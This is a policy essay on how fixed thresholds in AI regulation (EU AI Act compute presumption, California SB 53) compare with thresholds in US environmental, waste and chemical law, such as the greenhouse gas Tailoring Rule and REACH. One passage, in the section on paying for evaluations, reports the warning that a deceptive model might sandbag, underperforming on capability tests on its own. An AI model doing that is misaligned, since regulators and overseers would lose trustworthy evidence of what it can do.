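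A provider whose model has been designated must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. These waits are long for a model that improves or falls behind its rivals within a year.

#### Contesting the presumption

According to the European Commission's official page *Article 52*, a provider that contests the presumption presents its arguments with its notification to the Commission. The notification is due within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of the provider learning that it will.

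A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP knows from the start that it will cross the threshold, so on the article's wording it should notify the Commission before the model exists. At that stage it can describe its training data and intended uses, but it has no model to test, so it can't report what the model is able to do. Compute is useful to regulators because it gives them early notice, but that notice comes before the developer can produce the best evidence in its favour.

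The notification duty also applies to a model that meets the capability definition without crossing 10^25. A small laboratory with an unusually efficient training method might have to notify the Commission because its model matches the most advanced ones, and it could learn this only by testing the model against them.

### Paying to find out

Under a capability threshold, a developer must run a testing programme to find out whether it is covered, whereas a compute threshold requires only a multiplication. Heim and Koessler say thorough evaluations take significant effort but do not estimate their cost. If an evaluation cost $1 million, it would add 1.4% to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run and 14% to that of a 10^25 FLOP run. For a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, it would cost 14 times as much as the training. A capability threshold without a compute filter would therefore burden the smallest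 developers most, including many whose models would turn out to be harmless.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* why a general-purpose model is much harder to test than a tool built for one job. The haulage firm's vendor can test an applicant-ranking tool on past applicants it left out of the training data, because it knows the tool's task and what a correct answer looks like. A general-purpose model has no single task, so testers choose sample questions and hope the results predict how the model will behave in use. These questions are often very different from what people use the model for.

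The result also depends on how much effort the testers make. R1-Zero scored 10% in competition mathematics before its reinforcement learning, but a tester who used another fifth of the pretraining compute to train it further would have recorded a strong score. Smaller choices in testing can also change the result. Cursor's and Moonshot's scores for Kimi K2.5 on Terminal-Bench differed by 3.5 points, enough to put the same model on either side of a pass mark of 50.

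One successful demonstration proves that a model has an ability, but no number of failures proves that it doesn't. A regulator therefore needs only a few convincing results to designate a model, while a provider contesting the presumption has to show that serious attempts to find dangerous abilities have failed. This seems reasonable for a company the size of Google, but a ten-person company above the threshold would have to pay for the same search.

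Below the threshold, developers have an incentive to test less. A developer that tests thoroughly may find that its model has high-impact capabilities and must then notify the Commission, while one that tests little can truthfully say it found nothing. Heim and Koessler also warn that companies may choose easy tests or train a model to underperform on them, and that a deceptive model might underperform on its own, a behaviour called sandbagging. Developers that test thoroughly could therefore face duties that rivals with equally capable models avoid.

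### Designations and rebuttals so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model below 10^25 FLOP, or of a provider successfully contesting the presumption. Outsiders should eventually be able to follow these decisions, because the Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models. However, the list may not explain why a model is on it, because Article 52(6), as reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, protects trade secrets and confidential business information.

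The European Commission has begun formally requesting information under the EU AI Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of requests concerned safety and outside evaluation. The Commission did not name the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

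Another group of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. That number is an early indication of how many developers the lower, general-purpose tier reaches, though it excludes providers that had already complied. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, which would provide test results that don't depend on the developer's own effort.

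The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act in August, based on its declared 45 million monthly users in the EU, not on training compute or any test of what the model could do. The designation requires OpenAI to assess "systemic risks", and news reports such as The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026) can make it look as though the Commission has already used its separate power to designate AI models.

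## Greenhouse gas permits under the US Clean Air Act

Compute thresholds in AI law are only a few years old, so there is little experience of how fixed thresholds work as circumstances change. US air-pollution law has a longer record. In 1977 Congress set thresholds, in tons of pollution a year, to cover large factories and power plants. By 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected millions of small buildings, including shops and apartment blocks, to cross the same thresholds within months.

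### Whom Congress meant to cover

The Clean Air Act sets emission thresholds for two permit programmes. Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD), which protects air that already meets national standards, requires a permit to build a "major emitting facility" or to modify one so that it pollutes more. A facility is major if it could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons if it is in one of 28 listed industrial categories. Title V, which Congress added in 1990, requires an operating permit for facilities that could emit 100 tons a year. This permit gathers a facility's existing duties into one document and generally adds no new pollution limits.

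Construction permits are much more demanding, according to Stensvaag's *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (2008). The applicant must show that the new facility won't push pollution above legal limits, which can take a year of air monitoring. The permitting authority, usually a state, holds a public hearing and has up to a year to decide. The facility must also use the "best available control technology" for every regulated pollutant it emits, which officials determine case by case. Stensvaag estimates that the delay can be two years or more.

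He illustrates the value of staying under the threshold with a 1993 newspaper report about Louisiana-Pacific, a maker of wood panels. Its plant in Georgia emitted 1,500 tons of volatile organic chemicals a year, more than six times what the company had declared. Understating the emissions let the company avoid the permit process and open the plant a year before a similar one whose owner had reported accurately. Louisiana-Pacific later faced an $11.1 million penalty over its false reports, but said the penalty would not affect its earnings.

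EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010) gives the fullest account of whom Congress meant to regulate. A Senate committee wrote in 1977 that the permit process was reasonable for new power plants and steel mills, but potentially unreasonable for a small petrol dealer's storage tanks or a junior college's heating plant. Senator Edmund Muskie, the principal sponsor, told the Senate that its bill did not cover houses, dairies, farms, hospitals, schools and grocery stores.

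Committee reports and speeches are imperfect evidence, and the final Act differed from the Senate bill, which had no general 250-ton rule. But Congress also had an EPA memorandum estimating what a typical new plant of each kind would emit. A small boiler burning 1.3 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour would emit 2 tons a year, and EPA wrote that "most truly small boilers" would stay outside the programme. By EPA's figures, fewer than 100 new plants a year would cross the thresholds. Congress therefore knew roughly which plants the thresholds would cover when it set them.

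Small buildings came close to crossing the thresholds soon afterwards, because EPA at first counted what a facility would emit in the worst case, without its pollution controls. In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), a federal appeals court ruled that EPA had to take the controls into account. The court saw no reason to believe that Congress meant to treat the heating plant of a large high school as a major source.

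### How ordinary buildings came to cross the line

Burning fuel produces far more carbon dioxide than conventional pollutants. Natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million Btu. If the small boiler in the 1977 memorandum ran on gas at full capacity all year, it would emit about 670 tons of carbon dioxide. That is well above both thresholds, though Congress had good reason to think such a boiler was far below them.

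The Act counts what a facility has the potential to emit at full capacity. EPA assumed that a typical commercial building uses 15% of its heating capacity and a typical home 10%. On those assumptions, a shop that actually emitted 40 tons a year would count as emitting more than 250, and a large house that emitted 10 tons would reach the 100-ton threshold for an operating permit.

For decades the permit thresholds did not apply to greenhouse gases, because EPA interpreted "any air pollutant" in the permit programmes to mean any pollutant that the Act regulated. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Act's general definition of an air pollutant includes greenhouse gases. They were still unregulated in 2008, when Stensvaag called carbon dioxide "The Quintessential Unregulated Pollutant" in a section heading. In 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health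 and welfare, and it then set emission standards for new cars, which took effect on 2 January 2011. In EPA's view, regulating greenhouse gases from cars made them a regulated pollutant for buildings too, although Congress had not changed the thresholds and the buildings were the same.

The table gives EPA's estimates of the result, as reported in the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014).

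| | Before | With greenhouse gases at the 1977 and 1990 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for construction permits, per year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of running that programme | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
| Facilities needing operating permits | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of running that programme | $62 million | $21 billion |

The newly covered facilities would also have spent $147 billion getting operating permits. EPA estimated that preparing an application for a commercial or residential building would cost an average of $23,200 for an operating permit and $59,000 for a construction permit. Many operating permits would have been empty, because no pollution rules applied to the buildings that needed them.

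These numbers are estimates, because EPA intervened before the thresholds took effect for greenhouse gases. EPA first predicted about 40,000 construction permits a year, then doubled that after states and businesses commented on its proposal. It assumed that every affected owner would seek a full permit, although some would have accepted a binding cap on emissions to avoid one. A survey of 43 state and local agencies, based on actual rather than potential emissions, predicted a tenfold increase in construction permits and a 40-fold increase in operating permits. Even at those lower figures, the average wait for an operating permit would have grown from six months to almost ten years unless the agencies hired more staff.

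### The Tailoring Rule

EPA could have excluded greenhouse gases from the two programmes, but it believed the Act required it to include them, so it raised the thresholds instead. From January 2011, greenhouse gas requirements applied only to facilities that needed a permit anyway because of their other pollutants. A construction project at one of these facilities had to control greenhouse gases if it added at least 75,000 tons of them a year. From July 2011, a facility that could emit 100,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year also needed permits, even if it emitted little else. That was 400 times the Act's 250-ton threshold and 1,000 times its 100-ton threshold.

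EPA said that it might lower the thresholds later, though not below 50,000 tons before April 2016. It defended the change by arguing that applying the Act literally would produce absurd results, that the agency could not process so many permits, and that it was entitled to put a statute into effect one step at a time.

Before choosing the thresholds, EPA compared several levels, including the 25,000 tons it had first proposed. The combined programme costs below are costs to the permitting authorities, and the last column covers emissions from stationary sources such as buildings and power plants.

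| Who needs permits for greenhouse gases | Facilities in the programmes | Construction permits per year | Yearly cost | Share of greenhouse gas emissions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15,000 | 688 | $74 million | 0% |
| Only facilities that need permits anyway | 15,000 | 688 | $78 million | 65% |
| Also those above 100,000 tons | 15,550 | 1,605 | $105 million | 67% |
| Also those above 50,000 tons | 18,500 | 2,597 | $147 million | 70% |
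| Also those above 25,000 tons | 22,500 | 9,895 | $355 million | 75% |
| Everyone above the Act's 100 or 250 tons | 6.1 million | About 82,000 | $22.5 billion | 78% |

Lowering the threshold from 25,000 tons to the levels set in the Act would have added about six million facilities but only three percentage points of emissions. A small number of large facilities produce most of the emissions, so EPA could raise the thresholds greatly and lose very little coverage of emissions.

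The new federal thresholds did not automatically change state law, and many states that ran their own permit programmes with EPA's approval still had the old thresholds in their rules. EPA therefore withdrew its approval of 24 states' programmes where they covered greenhouse gas sources below the new thresholds, and asked the states to stop seeking approval for those parts.

### Why the agency could not change the number

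States and industry groups challenged the rules, and the Supreme Court decided the case in June 2014. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, first rejected EPA's view that the Act required it to count greenhouse gases. EPA had already narrowed "any air pollutant" to regulated pollutants, and nobody thought that a factory needed a permit for emitting steam or oxygen. The agency could therefore have read the phrase to exclude gases that facilities emit in such large quantities that the thresholds no longer make sense.

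The majority also held that EPA was not allowed to include greenhouse gases. Congress had designed the programmes for a relatively small number of large facilities that could bear the cost, and EPA had conceded that including greenhouse gases would make the programmes unrecognisable to the Congress that designed them. Scalia added that Congress must say so clearly if it wants to give an agency power over a significant part of the economy.

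The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that EPA could not save its reading of the Clean Air Act by raising the permit thresholds. An agency may interpret ambiguous words in a statute, but the Court found it hard to imagine anything less ambiguous than a precise number. EPA could decide how to spend its limited budget, but it could not change who was breaking the law. Because the Act lets private citizens sue polluters, owners of small buildings could still have faced lawsuits and penalties of up to $37,500 a day if EPA had only promised not to enforce the law against them.

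The facilities that needed permits anyway remained covered. The Court allowed EPA to require the best available control technology for their greenhouse gases, provided the amounts were more than trivial. It did not accept 75,000 tons as the cut-off, because EPA had not chosen the figure on that basis. The government's lawyer had told the justices that these facilities produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, and the others EPA wanted to add produced 3%. These figures differ from those in EPA's table, but both sets show that the ruling removed only a small share of emissions from the programmes.

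Leiter (2015) reports in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* that Scalia described the decision from the bench as essentially a win for the agency. The Center for Progressive Reform also expected the decision to have little effect on climate regulation, though its *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* misreports the two percentages as shares of facilities.

#### The two partial dissents

Four justices would have upheld the 100,000-ton threshold. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for them (U.S. Supreme Court, 2014), agreed with the majority that applying the 250-ton threshold to greenhouse gases would be absurd. He also agreed that the Act needed an unwritten exception, as a two-hour parking limit does for a driver trapped by a parade. But the Act covers "any source" of "any air pollutant", and he would have read the exception into "any source", exempting small sources instead of greenhouse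 gases. Congress had chosen 250 tons to spare small facilities, and he saw no sign that it wanted to exclude a dangerous pollutant.

Scalia replied that "any air pollutant" needed interpretation but the number did not. Breyer's solution fits the 1977 record better, because it would have exempted the buildings that senators wanted to exempt and kept the large plants covered. But reading "any" his way would also give an agency a lot of power, since it could replace 250 with 100,000 whenever it could show that the original number had become absurd.

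Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed with the majority about the thresholds but would have freed every facility from controlling greenhouse gases under PSD. He argued that the control requirement involves studying local air quality, while the effects of greenhouse gases are global. Officials must also weigh the benefits of each control against its costs, and EPA had admitted that nobody could calculate the benefit of one facility's reductions. Alito also pointed out that the majority's approach, which removed the over-inclusion, had the odd result that a plant could emit unlimited greenhouse gases without a permit if it emitted little of anything else.

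#### Later changes in administrative law

The majority reviewed EPA's reading under the *Chevron* doctrine, the rule of deference to agencies that *Loper Bright* ended in 2024. A court would now decide for itself whether the permit programmes include greenhouse gases. The ruling on the thresholds would probably survive, because the majority found them unambiguous.

Scalia's demand for clear authority has also become a general rule, the "major questions doctrine", which the Court applied by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists this doctrine and the end of *Chevron* deference among the legal obstacles to quickly updating regulatory definitions of frontier models.

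### Where the comparison with AI holds

Neither EPA nor the justices were writing about AI, so any lesson for compute thresholds is an inference. The situations are alike when a legislature writes a number into a statute, the quantity it measures grows, and the regulator has no power to change the number. The three state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, and the number of models above it is rising. If a regulator in one of these states lacked express power to revise the threshold, it could not do so merely because the threshold had begun to cover the wrong developers.

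The comparison does not hold where the law lets regulators update a threshold. The European Commission may amend the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, so raising it would be an ordinary use of its powers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the cost test.

AI law also doesn't cover the millions of ordinary actors who made the Clean Air Act case so extreme. Apartment buildings already had boilers, so their owners could become major sources without doing anything new. Few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and more will be able to only gradually, as prices fall. A legislature should have years to notice that more firms are crossing the threshold.

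Coverage could still expand suddenly if officials or courts changed what counts toward the threshold, which is closer to what happened with greenhouse gases. Under the cumulative reading of California's SB 53, every company that had fine-tuned a large enough open-weight model could become a frontier developer at once, without training anything larger.

The 2014 decision suggests that a court would probably keep the numerical threshold and read the surrounding words narrowly, such as "the person has used" in SB 53. A California court interpreting a state law would not have to follow the Supreme Court's approach. It would also have less evidence of the legislature's intentions if the record were as thin as the one in Illinois. In 2014 all nine justices accepted that Congress had not meant to cover small buildings, which the record from 1977 made easy to show.

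When EPA looked for a better threshold, it could also calculate how much of the problem each option would miss, because tons of greenhouse gas measure the harmful substance itself. An AI regulator could count the companies that a higher compute threshold would exempt, but it could not calculate how much of the problem that threshold would miss, because compute is only a rough indicator of what a model can do.

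Accidentally crossing a threshold is also less disruptive under the state AI laws than under the Clean Air Act. A building owner would have needed a permit before starting construction, so a backlog at the permit office would have delayed every applicant, including the large plants that Congress meant to regulate. The state AI laws require reports from frontier developers but don't require anyone to get permission before training a model.

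## Waste and chemical rules that attach to what a person does

The Clean Air Act's permit thresholds applied to buildings according to how much they could emit. Several other laws on dangerous materials apply to anyone who performs a certain act, such as producing waste, sending it for disposal or storing a listed chemical. A dry cleaner, a farm and a university can fall under the same law as an oil refinery. The nearest equivalent in AI law is the EU's definition of a provider. Most of these waste and chemical laws also set quantity thresholds, and officials have had decades to see whom those thresholds caught.

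### Hazardous waste by the month

The US Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 regulates hazardous waste from the moment someone creates it. EPA's *Categories of Hazardous Waste Generators* defines a generator as "any person who produces a hazardous waste", so a person's trade doesn't matter. A generator's duties depend on how much waste they produce in a calendar month. The regulations set much lower thresholds for "acutely hazardous" waste, which includes the most poisonous chemicals.

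| Category | Hazardous waste per month | Acutely hazardous waste per month |
|---|---|---|
| Very small generator | 100 kg or less | 1 kg or less |
| Small generator | More than 100 kg but less than 1,000 kg | 1 kg or less |
| Large generator | 1,000 kg or more | More than 1 kg |

Meeting the threshold in either column makes someone a large generator. A laboratory that throws out two kilograms of an acutely hazardous chemical in one month is a large generator for that month, even if it produces no other waste.

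A very small generator has three main duties, according to EPA. It must identify its hazardous waste, never hold more than 1,000 kg of it, and make sure it goes to someone authorised to handle it. Small and large generators must also notify the authorities that they exist. A large generator normally has 90 days to ship its waste, while a small one has 180.

The monthly total covers the whole site. EPA requires generators to include waste in "satellite" areas, where containers are kept near where people work. A campus with 400 laboratories that each produced only 2.5 kg a month would be a large generator.

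The waste rules add up the waste a site generates in a calendar month, so a firm can't escape a category by filling many small drums instead of one large one. The European Commission's guidelines on modified AI models leave open whether to add up a long series of small changes. The comparison fails after the waste leaves the site, because a drum can only be in one place, while thousands of people can download the same modified model.

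### Why university laboratories fitted badly

EPA wrote the generator rules with industrial production in mind. A factory usually produces large quantities of a few predictable kinds of waste, at a few points on the site. EPA's *Standards Applicable to Generators of Hazardous Waste* (2008) gives four reasons to treat university laboratories differently. These laboratories produce waste at many benches, often in several buildings. Each bench produces only a little of any one kind, and the kinds change with the research. Most of the people producing the waste are students, who are harder to train than employees because they soon leave.

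The standard rules required a generator to decide, at the place and time a material became waste, whether it was legally hazardous, and to assign it the right code. In a chemistry department, that decision often fell to the student handling the material. Universities consistently told EPA over the years that this was their greatest problem with the rules.

In 1984, Congress directed EPA to identify the problems that educational institutions had with hazardous waste and to study safe ways of handling it, according to EPA's *Managing Hazardous Waste at Academic Laboratories Rulemaking*. Legislators therefore knew that the law covered universities and did not exempt them, so universities were not accidental targets, at least after that year. The problem EPA had to fix was how the duties worked inside a laboratory.

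The fix took 24 years. EPA reported to Congress in 1989, then tested different approaches with three New England universities and with ten research institutions that worked with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a medical research charity. It held a public meeting in 2003, proposed a rule in 2006 and issued the final version in December 2008.

### The academic laboratories rule

The 2008 rule is optional. A university that chooses it can call its laboratory waste "unwanted material" until a trained professional has examined it. The professional must decide whether the waste is hazardous before it leaves the laboratory, or within four days of its arrival at a central storage area on the site. Students only have to label the container well enough for an emergency crew to know what is in it and for the professional to classify it later.

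In return, the university must write a laboratory management plan, train everyone who works in a laboratory to the level their duties require, and remove waste on a regular schedule. If a laboratory accumulates more than 55 gallons of waste, the university has ten days to remove it. The university must follow the first part of the plan, which covers matters such as labelling, but departing from the second part, which describes its best practices, is not a violation.

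The rule also changed what counts toward the monthly total. Laboratories tend to keep old and sometimes unstable chemicals for years, partly because throwing them all out at once could push the whole university into a higher category. Each laboratory can now hold one clean-out of up to 30 days in any 12 months without the waste counting toward the university's category. This change probably made laboratories safer as well as cheaper to run.

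#### Which laboratories can use it

Eligibility depends on a laboratory's ownership or affiliation. Colleges and universities qualify, as do non-profit research institutes and teaching hospitals that a university owns or has a formal written affiliation with. Government laboratories, commercial research laboratories and unaffiliated non-profits do not. Companies, federal agencies and research organisations that the 2006 proposal had left out asked EPA to include them. In the final rule, EPA added affiliated institutes and hospitals but kept the rest out, reasoning that commercial and government laboratories have trained employees who are answerable for their work.

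That reasoning fits most cases but not all. According to EPA's *Frequent Questions About Managing Hazardous Waste at Academic Laboratories*, a laboratory that a university manages in a public building can't use the rule unless the building's owner is itself an eligible institution, even though the students and the waste are the same. Art studios and photographic laboratories can qualify, but a car-maintenance class probably can't, because its waste usually goes into drums too big for one person to handle.

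New York's AI law also exempts researchers by institution, but its exemption removes the duties altogether, while the waste rule gives universities a different set of duties.

#### How many institutions adopted it

EPA did not expect many universities to choose the new rule. It counted 1,580 eligible facilities nationwide. Most states run their own hazardous waste programmes and so did not have to adopt the rule, and EPA assumed that 21 of them would not. It also assumed that a facility would take part only if doing so saved money.

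| | Large generators | Small generators | Very small generators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible nationwide | 397 | 759 | 424 | 1,580 |
| In states that EPA expected to adopt the rule | 169 | 323 | 181 | 673 |
| Expected to opt in | 25 | 87 | 0 | 112 |

The expected savings were about $12,200 a year for a large generator and $1,000 for a small one. Very small generators would all have paid more, because they already had few duties.

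Adoption was higher than EPA had forecast. EPA's 2022 paperwork filing, *Generator Standards Applicable to Laboratories Owned by Eligible Academic Entities (Renewal)*, reports notices from 210 universities, 21 teaching hospitals and 15 non-profit institutes. These 246 participants are about twice the number forecast and roughly 16% of the facilities that were eligible in 2008. The number of separate institutions may be lower, because the filing counts "entities" in its text and "sites" in its table. EPA expected 71 more sites to join over the next three years and one institution to leave.

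The low share does not show that the rule failed. Many universities could not choose it because their state had not adopted it. EPA's *Where is the Managing Hazardous Waste at Academic Laboratories Rule in Effect?* explains that the rule applied immediately only in places without their own authorised programme, such as Iowa and Alaska. Other universities already had a system that worked. A university also has to move every laboratory under the same EPA identification number at once, so it can't try the rule in the chemistry department first.

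The rule still requires paperwork, which EPA estimated in 2022 at about 590 hours a year for each participant. That estimate assumes that every institution has 400 laboratories with 15 containers each, which must be too many for a small college. EPA never put a figure on the health or environmental benefits. The adoption numbers show that a few hundred institutions preferred the alternative, but they do not show whether their laboratories have had fewer accidents.

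### Superfund and the restaurant's rubbish

The Superfund law, which Congress passed in 1980, makes people pay to clean up contaminated land. Those liable include the owners and operators of a dump, anyone who "arranged for" the disposal of hazardous substances there, and some of those who transported them. The government does not have to prove carelessness, and the disposal may have been legal when it happened. Unless a court can find a reasonable way to divide the harm, a single contributor can be liable for the whole cost.

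The original statute set no minimum quantity for arrangers. In *B.F. Goodrich v. Murtha* (1992), a federal appeals court held that towns could be liable for sending ordinary household rubbish to a landfill if it contained hazardous substances, which could come from discarded batteries, paint or cleaning products.

The government mostly pursued large companies, which then sued smaller ones for a share of the bill. Barbara Williams, who had owned a small restaurant in Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, told Congress that she was drawn into a lawsuit over a landfill that had taken her restaurant's rubbish. Someone in her position might owe very little but still needed a lawyer to establish that.

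Congress first tried to help small contributors in 1986, when it amended the law to encourage EPA to settle with them early. Those who settled were protected from further claims, but they still had to negotiate and pay. In the 1990s EPA adopted a policy of not pursuing the very smallest contributors, but that policy could not by itself stop private companies from suing them.

In January 2002, a new law removed liability for anyone who contributed less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solid material containing hazardous substances to a site on the national priority list, if at least part of the disposal took place before April 2001. A separate exemption covers the ordinary rubbish of householders, small businesses and small charities.

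Two details made the exemption useful to people without lawyers. A private company that sues for a contribution has to prove that the defendant was above the limit, which matters because few restaurants keep records of what they threw away 20 years ago. If the defendant is exempt, the company must also pay the defendant's reasonable legal costs.

Someone who contributed a small amount loses the exemption if the government finds that their material added, or could add, significantly to the cost of the clean-up. Congress evidently understood that 150 pounds of one substance can be much worse than 150 pounds of another.

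Under the cumulative reading of SB 53, a start-up that becomes a frontier developer by spending $700 on fine-tuning would be in much the same position as the restaurant owner, because its legal status would depend mostly on what someone else did. A minimum contribution would help the start-up in the same way, but FLOP are a worse guide to danger than pounds of solid waste are to clean-up costs, because a cheap fine-tune can strip the safeguards from a powerful model.

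### Farms, propane and chemical security

In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security the power to regulate security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack or rob. The department's rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, listed more than 300 chemicals. Anyone holding a listed chemical above its threshold quantity had to complete an online questionnaire. The department then decided which sites were high-risk, and only those had to write and follow a security plan.

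The draft list of April 2007 set the threshold for propane at 7,500 pounds, or roughly 1,800 gallons. Many farms heat poultry houses or dry grain with propane, and a few ordinary tanks could hold that much. Farm groups and propane sellers objected that the rule would reach thousands of rural customers nobody considered terrorist targets.

The department's final list, in November 2007, raised the propane threshold to 60,000 pounds, its estimate of the most that non-industrial customers such as farms and restaurants typically used. It also let facilities leave propane in tanks holding 10,000 pounds or less out of their totals. A large farm with ten such tanks could hold up to 100,000 pounds without reporting any of it. In early 2008 the department indefinitely postponed the questionnaire for farms that held listed chemicals for growing crops or raising animals.

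Universities had a similar complaint, because the draft set the threshold for some chemicals at "any amount", which, taken literally, meant that one bottle in a storeroom would have triggered a report. The final list replaced those entries with specific quantities. For chemicals listed because of the danger of a release, it also excluded amounts used in a laboratory under the supervision of a technically qualified person. Chemicals listed because someone might steal them to make a weapon still counted, since supervision would not deter a thief.

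Tens of thousands of facilities completed the questionnaire, and by the end the department classed about 3,200 as high-risk. The design is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend for training compute. However, an official could visit a farm and check the size of its tanks, while a company can move a model to another country in an afternoon.

Congress had only ever authorised the programme for limited periods, and the careful changes to the propane threshold did not stop it from ending when the last authorisation expired in July 2023. The House had voted by a large majority to extend it, but an objection in the Senate blocked the quick procedure that supporters needed. After the programme expired, the government could not require reports, carry out compulsory inspections or check facilities' staff against its terrorist watch list.

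### Ordinary plants and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, requires member states to declare plants that work with listed weapons agents and their ingredients, as well as some plants that have never handled a listed chemical. A plant site must be declared if in the previous year it made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted "discrete organic chemicals", a class that includes most individual carbon compounds. A site must also be declared if any one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a single such compound containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which many chemical weapons contain.

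The drafters deliberately set these thresholds to catch makers of fertiliser, plastics ingredients and medicines. Some factories that make pesticides or drugs have flexible equipment that could be switched to making a nerve agent, and a list of chemicals would not identify them. The convention exempts sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives, including many oil refineries.

The drafters kept the duties light to limit the burden. A site reports its output in broad ranges, so it does not have to reveal its products to competitors. Sites above 200 tonnes may be inspected, but the treaty caps each country's yearly inspections at no more than 20 for this category and one other combined. Member states have declared more than 4,000 such sites, so most go many years without an inspection.

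With broad ranges, a very large plant that can only make urea looks much the same on paper as an adaptable one that could make something dangerous, and may look more important because it produces more. Tonnage is a better measure of the industry's size than of its potential for misuse.

The EU's lower tier for general-purpose AI models similarly places light duties on a wide group of developers whose products could be adapted to many purposes. Making a weapon at a chemical plant still requires obtaining the ingredients and running the reactors, which inspectors can look for, but a user who adapts a downloaded model may need only a few processors.

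### The research exemption for new chemicals

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify EPA before it manufactures a chemical that is not already on the national inventory. Without an exception, chemists would have to file a notice for every new molecule they made, and many make several a week and throw most of them away.

The exception applies to substances made "only in small quantities solely for research and development". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how it works. The exception sets no fixed weight limit, and a quantity is small if it is no greater than the research reasonably needs. A few grams might be too much for one project, while several kilograms might be acceptable for another. The manufacturer has to review what it already knows about the substance's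 health risks and warn its staff and anyone else who may come into contact with it.

The regulation also requires that a technically qualified person use the substance or directly supervise its use. That person must have the training or experience to understand the risks and be responsible for keeping them low. The review of health data isn't required if the work stays within laboratories that follow prudent practices for handling substances of unknown toxicity. A student can therefore make a new compound without anyone sending paperwork to EPA.

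Selling the substance for another purpose ends the exemption. A company that wants to try a new chemical on a few customers must apply for a separate test-marketing exemption and persuade EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk. Its application must give the maximum quantity, the maximum numbers of customers and people exposed, and the length of the trial.

In their summary, Stix and colleagues apply the risk assessment and the warnings to *non-commercial* research, which seems to be a mistake. The definition of that term, which they quote in a footnote, comes from a separate provision that excludes such research from the notice requirement, as long as nobody intends an eventual commercial use. The conditions on small quantities and supervision therefore matter mainly to companies, and a university doing purely academic chemistry has even fewer duties under this law than their report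 suggests.

The AI Act's research exemption requires a "sole purpose" too, but it has no condition about quantity or supervision. A quantity limit would be hard to apply to AI models. A chemist who sends a colleague ten grams of a compound has supplied only ten grams, and the colleague would have to synthesise any more, whereas a model posted on a public website can be copied without limit. A limit on the number of people with access, as in test marketing, would be easier to apply, though it would rule out the open publication that machine-learning conferences encourage.

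### Downstream users under REACH

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, dates from 2006 and puts most of the work on manufacturers and importers. A company that makes or imports a substance in quantities of 10 tonnes a year or more must generally assess its safety. If the substance is hazardous, the assessment has to describe how customers can use it safely. Customers receive these descriptions, called exposure scenarios, with the safety data sheet.

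A customer that uses the substance at work is a *downstream user*. For example, a furniture workshop might buy a solvent-based varnish whose exposure scenario covers brushing it on in a ventilated room. If the workshop sprays the varnish instead, that use falls outside the scenario, and the workshop must normally prepare its own safety report. It must also inform the European Chemicals Agency.

The workshop can avoid this by going back to the brush, buying from a supplier whose scenario includes spraying, or asking its present supplier to assess spraying and add it. The regulation gives customers the right to tell a supplier about a use for this purpose, although the supplier can refuse on health or environmental grounds.

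Users don't have to write the report if they use less than one tonne of the substance or mixture a year in total. A similar exemption covers some product research. Under either exemption, users still have to consider the risks, take suitable precautions and tell the agency, on a short form, that they are relying on it. The agency can therefore learn about unusual uses.

The regulation's definition of scientific research also sets a one-tonne limit and requires controlled conditions. Pistillo proposed borrowing these tests of scale and purpose for the AI Act.

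The furniture workshop is in a similar position to the haulage firm that has its office chatbot score job applicants. But the haulage firm takes on duties for the whole system, while the workshop has to assess only its own use of the varnish, and the supplier stays responsible for everything in its original assessment. REACH fits the duty more closely to what the user changed. It can do this because a varnish has few uses and a supplier can describe them in advance, whereas nobody could list every use of a chatbot.

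### What AI researchers have drawn from these laws

The Apollo Research report is about AI systems that companies use internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them, not about whom thresholds capture. Stix and colleagues looked in other industries for rules that apply before a product reaches the market. They reviewed seven fields, including medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors, then concentrated on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. They chose these because accidents could be severe, fast, widespread and hard to undo, and they expect the same of advanced AI.

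The report found that in all three fields the government regulates some activities long before anything is sold. US laboratories must register before holding certain dangerous microbes or toxins, and must have security, biosafety and emergency plans. A company needs a permit to test an unregistered pesticide. Based on these examples, the report recommends that AI companies assess risks before using a powerful system internally, share the results with selected government bodies, draw up emergency plans, and limit which employees have access. It traces the last idea to the cap on how many people may receive a chemical during test marketing.

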